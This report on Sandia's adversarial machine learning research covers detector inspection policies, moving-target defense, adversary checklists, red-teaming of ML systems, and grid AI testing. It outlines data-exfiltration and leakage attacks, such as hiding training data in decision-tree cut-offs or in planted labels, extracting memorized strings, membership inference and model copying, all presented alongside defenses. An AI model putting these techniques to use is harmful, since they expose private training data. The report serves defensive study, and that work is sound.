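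Wendt was nevertheless fairly hopeful about the long run, because attackers also had the advantage in the early days of spam and computer intrusion. No single invention ended either problem, but defenders built up methods that now stop a wide variety of attacks. Wendt expected machine learning to follow the same course and argued for starting work on defenses before attacks became common. The comparison is reasonable but may be too optimistic, since Wendt also cites research suggesting that some evasion attacks exploit something fundamental in how current models learn. If so, patching individual flaws would be less effective than it is with ordinary software.

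Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks* (2025) describes LoRID, which tries to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. LoRID uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Too much denoising also removes real detail and too little leaves the attack in place, so the method repeats several light rounds. It also uses a mathematical technique, tensor factorization, to pick out a kind of pattern common in altered images. LoRID outperformed other methods in every test, against both white-box and black-box attacks. However, the tests used standard public image collections, and a defense can outperform other methods and still let some attacks through.

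### Deciding what to inspect

Sandia's network-security researchers assumed that attackers would adapt to any detector and studied how defenders should plan for that. An intrusion detector watches activity on a computer network and flags what looks malicious, usually producing more alerts than the staff can examine. *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2016), the summary of an LDRD project, lists three weaknesses in detectors based on machine learning. They always give the same output for the same input, so an attacker can work out their rules. They estimate whether something is malicious but don't determine what a busy staff should do about it. They also don't account for how attackers will react.

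The project's main idea was to separate prediction from decision, according to its October 2016 report, *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, by Davis, Dunlavy and colleagues. An ordinary learning algorithm estimates how likely each input is to be malicious. A second calculation uses those estimates and a model of the attacker to determine what to inspect.

One of the report's co-authors had already presented the mathematics. Vorobeychik (2013), in *Cyber Games*, defined the problem with these quantities, where x is a possible input, such as an email or a sequence of actions on a network:

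| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p(x) | Estimated probability that x is malicious |
| q(x) | Probability that the defender inspects or blocks x |
| G(x) | Value of letting x through if it is harmless |
| V(x) | What an attacker who prefers x gains if it succeeds |
| λ | How fast an attack loses value as the attacker alters it |
| P_S, P_A | Shares of attackers who are static and dynamic |

A static attacker reuses an existing tool and never changes it. Such an attacker can expect to gain v_S(x) = V(x)·(1 − q(x)). A dynamic attacker considers every alternative x′ and chooses the best, so gains

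v_A(x) = the maximum over x′ of V(x)·e^(−λ‖x − x′‖)·(1 − q(x′))

The exponential term makes the attacker pay for moving away from the preferred attack. If λ is zero, all versions work equally well. If it is very large, only the original is of any use. The defender then chooses q to maximize

Σ [(1 − p(x))·G(x)·(1 − q(x)) − p(x)·(P_S·v_S(x) + P_A·v_A(x))]

subject to a limit on the total amount of inspection. The first part is the benefit of leaving harmless activity alone, and the second is the damage from attacks that get through. Although the formula contains a maximum, the defender can replace it with a list of conditions requiring v_A(x) to be at least as large as the gain from each alternative. That turns the whole problem into a linear program, a type that standard software solves well.

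Most detectors use a much simpler policy, inspecting every input whose p(x) exceeds a threshold. Vorobeychik proved that this is the best policy if all attackers are static and inspection is unlimited. If inspection is limited, the defender should start with the most suspicious inputs above the threshold and work down until reaching the limit. Neither result holds once attackers adapt. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* points out that a rational attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold.

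To illustrate the difference, suppose an attack comes in three versions, worth 20, 15 and 12 to the attacker if they succeed. The first is the most effective but also looks the most suspicious. Harmless activity resembles each version equally often, and the defender has time to inspect only a third of it. The probabilities of inspecting the three versions must therefore add up to 100%.

| Policy | Inspection of versions 1, 2 and 3 | Static attacker's average gain | Dynamic attacker's average gain |
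|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 15 |
| Partly random | 80%, 20%, 0% | 4 | 12 |
| Fully random | 50%, 33%, 17% | 10 | 10 |

Under the fixed threshold, the dynamic attacker switches to the second version and always succeeds. Under the fully random policy, every version carries some risk, and the attacker can expect a gain of 10 from any of them. But this policy lets through half the attacks from people who never adapt, while the threshold catches them all. The threshold minimizes the average gain when fewer than about 57% of attackers are dynamic. The partly random policy is best between there and 75%, and the fully random one is best above that.

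Vorobeychik tested the approach on a public collection of email from 2005 to 2008, half of it spam. Trained on the 2005 messages and tested on all four years, the method improved on the baseline by 10–20%. These spammers had adapted to real filters, though not to this one. Against a simulated attacker who responded optimally to the policy, the method improved on the alternatives by nearly 100% in some cases. This test favored the method because the attacker followed the formula the defender had planned for. Vorobeychik therefore also tried attackers who differed from the formula, first with errors of about 30% in its parameters and then with a different rule for how an altered attack loses value, but neither change made much difference.

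The model assumes that the attacker knows q(x), the defender's inspection policy. This assumption is pessimistic, and Vorobeychik planned to relax it, but later work gave some reason to keep it. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently copy it. In the proof, the attacker collects examples of the classifier's decisions and uses them as labels. Fitting a rule to those labels is the same kind of learning problem the defender has already solved, so the same algorithm will work.

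### Moving-target defense

Randomizing between classifiers makes them harder to copy. It is one form of moving-target defense, also called dynamic defense, in which the defense constantly changes. CADA investigated such defenses, and Kegelmeyer lists a 2013 paper by Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass, *Moving Target Defense for Adaptive Adversaries*, among the project's publications. Vorobeychik and Li credit Colbaugh and Glass with showing that, under restrictive assumptions about the attacker, a defender with two equally accurate classifiers should choose between them at random with equal probability.

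Vorobeychik and Li extended this to classifiers of unequal accuracy. If the defender picks one of two classifiers at random for each input, the attacker's best copy will be wrong at a rate equal to the share of inputs on which the two disagree, multiplied by the probability of picking the one used less often. If the classifiers have error rates of 4% and 6% and disagree on 10% of inputs, choosing by coin flip makes the attacker's copy wrong 5% of the time and raises the defender's own error rate from 4% to 5%.

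Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender's best policy is nearly always either a fair coin flip between the two classifiers or exclusive use of the better one, rather than a gradual shift toward the better one as its advantage grows. The coin flip is best against highly targeted attacks, and the better classifier is usually best against indiscriminate ones. In experiments on spam, they also found that classifiers trained on plenty of data tend to agree with each other, so randomizing between them does little to confuse an attacker. The method therefore works best when the classifiers are less accurate, which limits its practical value.

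The inspection model is also hard to scale, because an input with only 30 yes-or-no features can take more than a billion forms, and the linear program needs a value of q for each. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) reduces the problem by representing q with a compact formula instead of a full list and by considering only a few of the attacker's options at first. The method finds the best policy against those options, calculates the attacker's best reply, adds that reply to the options, and repeats.

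The summary of the 2016 project describes a plan to have people with red-team experience try to get past an intrusion detector, then use their behavior to build a better model of an attacker. The abstract of the report by Davis and colleagues mentions user studies in realistic settings but gives no results from them. Vorobeychik's large gains came in tests with simulated attackers that always made the best available move, whereas human attackers might make mistakes or find options that the model left out.

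## How Sandia tests robustness and what it advises

The apparent strength of an attack or defense depends on what the experimenter allows the attacker to do. Kegelmeyer therefore argues that good work on adversarial machine learning must describe a specific adversary, including at least its goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. Writing these down exposes unrealistic assumptions.

By this standard, most of the early research on evasion was unrealistic. It assumed an attacker who wanted a neural network to misclassify an image, knew all the network's internal parameters, could run it freely, and could change any pixel by any amount as long as people would not notice the change.

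Kegelmeyer contrasts this with a 2019 attack on hospital scans, which had been "proven realistic". The attacker wants doctors to diagnose lung cancer in one particular patient. To do this, the attacker must know what healthy and cancerous scans look like and be able to intercept images inside the hospital's computer system. The main effort is in planting malware there. When triggered, the malware uses a generative network to add a tumor that fits the patient's own scan. The attacker doesn't need to know the parameters of anybody else's model.

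Some attackers don't need machine learning. Kegelmeyer cites the artist Simon Weckert, who pulled a handcart full of smartphones along a street and made Google Maps show a traffic jam.

### Applying the list to the safeguards images

Kegelmeyer's five items also help in judging the Sandia experiment in which a model misclassified every altered picture of uranium cylinders.

| Item | In the experiment | At an inspected facility |
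|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model misclassify an image | Make it miss a particular container |
| Knowledge | The model's internal parameters, which the method normally requires | Probably not the model, but perhaps the public Limbo images |
| Capabilities | Change any pixel after the camera has taken the picture | Move, cover or repaint objects and change the lighting |
| Costs | Only the size of the change | The risk of exposure, and the expense of any break-in |
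| Strategy | Calculate the smallest change that works | Whatever is cheapest, perhaps a tarpaulin |

An inspector should be most skeptical about the capabilities an attack assumes. A country that could rewrite the inspectors' image files could replace a picture of a cylinder with an older one of an empty floor, which would fool people as well as the classifier. Changing the pixels invisibly would fool only the classifier, so an inspector who looked at the picture would still see the cylinder.

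The assumption that the attacker knows the model is also doubtful, since inspectors have no reason to give their model to the countries they inspect. It is less far-fetched, though, because an attacker could train a substitute on the public Limbo images and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the real model. The experiment was too hard on the attacker in one respect, since a physical disguise can be visible as long as it looks innocent.

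There is still a good case for testing against an attacker with unrealistic advantages. A defense that withstands someone who knows everything about it should also withstand people who know less. If it relies on secrecy, it may fail as soon as the model leaks. Sandia's adversaries may include foreign governments, whose knowledge is hard to estimate. Wendt describes how new attacks quickly overcame most defenses, which is another reason not to assume a weak attacker.

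The defender learns most from such a test when the defense passes. When it fails, as the unprotected model did in the safeguards experiment, the defender learns that a weakness exists but not whether a real adversary could exploit it. The five items don't have to be equally pessimistic. In their 2018 network study, Kegelmeyer and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew exactly how the analysis worked but could only add links from a single page. The equivalent for safeguards would be an attacker who has the inspectors' model but can change only what is in front of the camera.

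### Explanation against security

A defender can limit an attacker's knowledge by making the model reveal less, but this also makes its answers harder for legitimate users to judge. Kegelmeyer's example is a system that identifies vehicles as friend or foe, with five classes: enemy tank, enemy truck, friendly tank, friendly truck, and a bus full of schoolchildren. If the system reports only "enemy tank", the scores behind that answer, in the same order, might be 0.7, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, or 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. (Both sets on the slide add up to 0.9, not 1, so they are only rough illustrations.) In the second set, the bus is the next most likely answer, and a user who knew that would presumably hold fire.

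But detailed scores also help an attacker recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles, just as they exposed a face in Kegelmeyer's face-recognition example. Kegelmeyer argues more generally that explanations both require and produce knowledge of the model, and that such knowledge helps attackers. The same applies to heat maps, which show which parts of an image influenced the answer.

One compromise would be to report only the label but add a warning whenever the bus score passes some level. This would tell the user the most important fact and give the attacker much less information.

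### How training data leak out

A model can reveal training data even when it outputs only a label. In *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019) called machine learning "a leaky black box" and described six kinds of exposure, drawn mostly from research outside Sandia.

Two of them require malicious training code. In one, the code compresses and encrypts the training data, converts the result to digits, and hides the digits in the model's parameters. In the slides' example, a decision tree has a cut-off of 0.323750. The code keeps the first two decimal places and replaces the rest with 9833, giving 0.329833. The tree works almost as before, and anyone who can read its cut-offs and knows the scheme can reassemble the data.

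The other kind of malicious code works even if users see only the model's output labels. It adds meaningless artificial images to the training data and labels each one 1 or 0 to encode a secret picture in binary. The model learns these labels, and the attacker later submits the same images and reads the labels the model returns. A grayscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, at eight bits per pixel, would take 6,272 artificial images.

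The other four exploit honestly built models:

- **Memorization.** A program that predicts text may have memorized a rare string, such as a Social Security number. The attacker types "My SSN is", takes the digit with the highest score, adds it to the prompt, and repeats.
- **Recovering training examples.** This is the attack on detailed scores that threatens the friend-or-foe system.
- **Confirming that a record was in the training data.** Models are often more certain about examples they trained on. The attacker builds a substitute model, records its scores for examples inside and outside its training data, and trains a second model to tell the two apart. In the slides, one of the examples from inside has top scores of 0.69, 0.15 and 0.11, and one from outside has 0.42, 0.30 and 0.21.
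- **Copying the model.** An attacker who has trained a copy on the model's answers can use it to help infer the training data.

Sandia was also working on a more exact form of copying. A decision tree's output jumps when an input crosses a cut-off, so carefully chosen queries can locate the cut-off precisely. An attacker who could do this would recover the digits hidden in the parameters without seeing inside the model. Kegelmeyer and colleagues concluded that limiting attackers to black-box access can't prevent this theft, although they described the method as work in progress and gave no success rates.

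Their advice included being wary of code and trained networks from other people, and using no more parameters, or decimal places, than the task needs. Rounding 0.329833 to 0.33, for instance, destroys the hidden digits. They also recommended learning about differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model. A randomized training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible models,

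P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11, so the finished model reveals very little about that person. Training methods achieve this by adding random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The guarantee holds only if the training code actually follows the method.

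### Testing a whole system

Researchers usually test a model by itself, but an attacker can target any part of the system around it. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), Smith, Martinez and colleagues proposed a method that adapts red teaming to systems containing machine learning, but they did not report a trial of it.

Their assessors examine how well the model performs, whether an attacker can reach it through the supporting software, and whether it withstands adversarial machine learning. The supporting software matters because an attacker who can edit a configuration file may be able to raise the threshold for an alarm or swap in a different model without calculating anything.

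A red-team assessment has eight steps. The assessors agree on the goal and scope, assemble a team, study the documentation, and find where somebody could influence the model. They then identify weaknesses, exploit them, work out the effect on the system's purpose, and write a report. In the slides *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, Smith (2023) contrasted this with ordinary testing, which checks a system against its requirements. A red team looks for weaknesses even in a system that meets all its requirements.

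Assessors often receive only the documentation and the finished system. Smith and colleagues rated much of what assessors don't receive as "critical", meaning that assessors can't satisfactorily complete that part of the assessment without it.

| What assessors may need | For the supporting software | For performance | For attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
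| Machine-learning source code | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| Operating environment | Critical | Low | Low |
| Documentation | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The assessors should, if possible, retrain the model themselves and test it on independent data from the place where it will operate. Such data would help expose the label tampering that distorted cross-validation results in Sandia's poisoning experiments. Smith and colleagues also want separate scores for important or rare groups in the data, which would have exposed the attack on truck recordings.

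The article ends with a rubric that rates risk as high, medium or low. For trust in the model, a low rating requires defenses against attack, explanations that an expert has verified, and a measure of uncertainty. Any one of these can be enough for a medium rating, so a model with no defenses could qualify. Defenses also count even if they wouldn't withstand an attacker who knows about them, although the article says that defenses have had limited success.

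Explanations earn a higher score on the rubric, but Kegelmeyer warns that they help attackers. The two positions are compatible if assessors see everything and ordinary users see only what they need.

### Radar and natural variation

Sandia's research on radar target recognition is a detailed example of testing performance without an adversary. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects into a sharp image, and a classifier then identifies the vehicles in it. In *Exploring Characteristics of Neural Network Architecture Computation for Enabling SAR ATR*, Melzer, Severa and colleagues compared 53 networks on two public datasets, each with ten types of vehicle. In MSTAR, the training and test images are both real but taken from slightly different angles. In SAMPLE, the training images are simulated and the test images are real.

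The best single network scored 99.95% on MSTAR, and the best on SAMPLE scored 96.88%. Training settings greatly affected the scores. One network scored 17.17% on SAMPLE with settings the team had chosen by hand, and 91.97% with settings found by an automated search.

These scores are probably too high. The same individual vehicles appear in the training and test images, and the team used the test images to choose the settings. Melzer and colleagues acknowledged both problems and warned that "overfitting is likely". The MSTAR images also contain no clutter, partly hidden vehicles or lookalikes.

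In a companion study, *Exploring SAR ATR with Neural Networks*, Melzer, Severa and Vineyard raised accuracy on SAMPLE to 99.26%, partly by adding varied versions of the training images. They also measured how much results changed when they repeated the training, since one network may beat another by luck, and made heat maps to see what the networks relied on. According to Sandia News' *Recognize radar targets quickly and accurately*, a network might be responding to the vehicle, its shadow or the background.

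The difference between simulated and real radar images is a natural variation, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for changes that make the network fail. A network could therefore score 99.26% on real images and still misclassify nearly all of them after small deliberate changes. The published accuracy figures don't measure this risk. The heat maps might hint at it, since a network that relies on the background would be easier to fool by parking the vehicle somewhere else.

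### Testing AI for the power grid

Sandia's newest work on testing concerns energy. On August 18, 2026, Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* announced four projects under AI-FORTS, a Department of Energy program on AI for energy security. Three mainly use AI to defend the grid. CyPhyAI will choose and carry out responses to attacks, CALYPSO will detect threats and explain their causes to operators, and GANDALF will use language models to find anomalies in grid data.

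The fourth, STAISYS, will test the AI itself. Its team plans to put AI tools into emulated energy systems, which reproduce a real system's behavior in software, and simulate attacks. The team will write realistic threat models, much as Kegelmeyer recommends. It will also run large statistical experiments to estimate how much harm each kind of attack does and how uncertain that estimate is. This would go beyond the safeguards experiment, which counted misclassified images but did not measure the effect on an inspection. Sandia's announcement describes the project's aims but includes no results.

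C2E2, the earlier project on which GANDALF builds, uses language models to prepare grid data for a second model, which detects and locates threats. According to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026), preparing the data by hand took about two months and led to 85% accuracy in detecting threats, while C2E2 takes a couple of hours to train and reaches 95%. The 95% figure doesn't measure how well C2E2 resists attacks on itself. The team still has to deal with hallucinations, in which a language model invents data and could cause a false alarm or hide a real threat.

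Lawrence Livermore already has a related testbed, Stormbreaker, for language models in power systems. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), Stormbreaker can make a task steadily harder until the model fails, or vary the prompts, tools and surroundings to measure their effects.

Sandia and Livermore have also red-teamed a language model together. In a short notice, Sandia said that a joint team had successfully carried out a pilot exercise on biosafety with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Department of Commerce, in response to an October 2024 national security memorandum. Sandia didn't name the model or report any findings, so the notice doesn't show whether the model was safe.

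### Practical advice

Kegelmeyer recommends spending 1% of a project's initial budget on describing the adversary, which would have been $12,500 of CADA's $1.25 million. Developers should also work from a security checklist, such as those from the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They should treat machine learning, including its supply chain, like any other part of a computer system.

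Kegelmeyer advises buyers to insist on getting the training data and white-box access to any system they purchase, and then to inspect it, though he warns that tools for this are scarce. He advises operators to reveal as little about the model as possible and to think carefully before providing explanations or anything more than a label.

Wendt wants government agencies, universities and companies to work together to build a collection of partial defenses. Kegelmeyer's list is such a collection, but most of its items are good habits that make an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice, and few would stop a capable attacker.

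Kegelmeyer headed the list "a distressingly shallow set of ideas" in 2023, repeating the heading from the 2019 slides on leaking data. In May 2024, another Sandia researcher, Evercita Eugenio, gave a version of the talk titled *Adversarial Machine Learning: What is it?* Eugenio dropped the heading but kept nearly all the advice.
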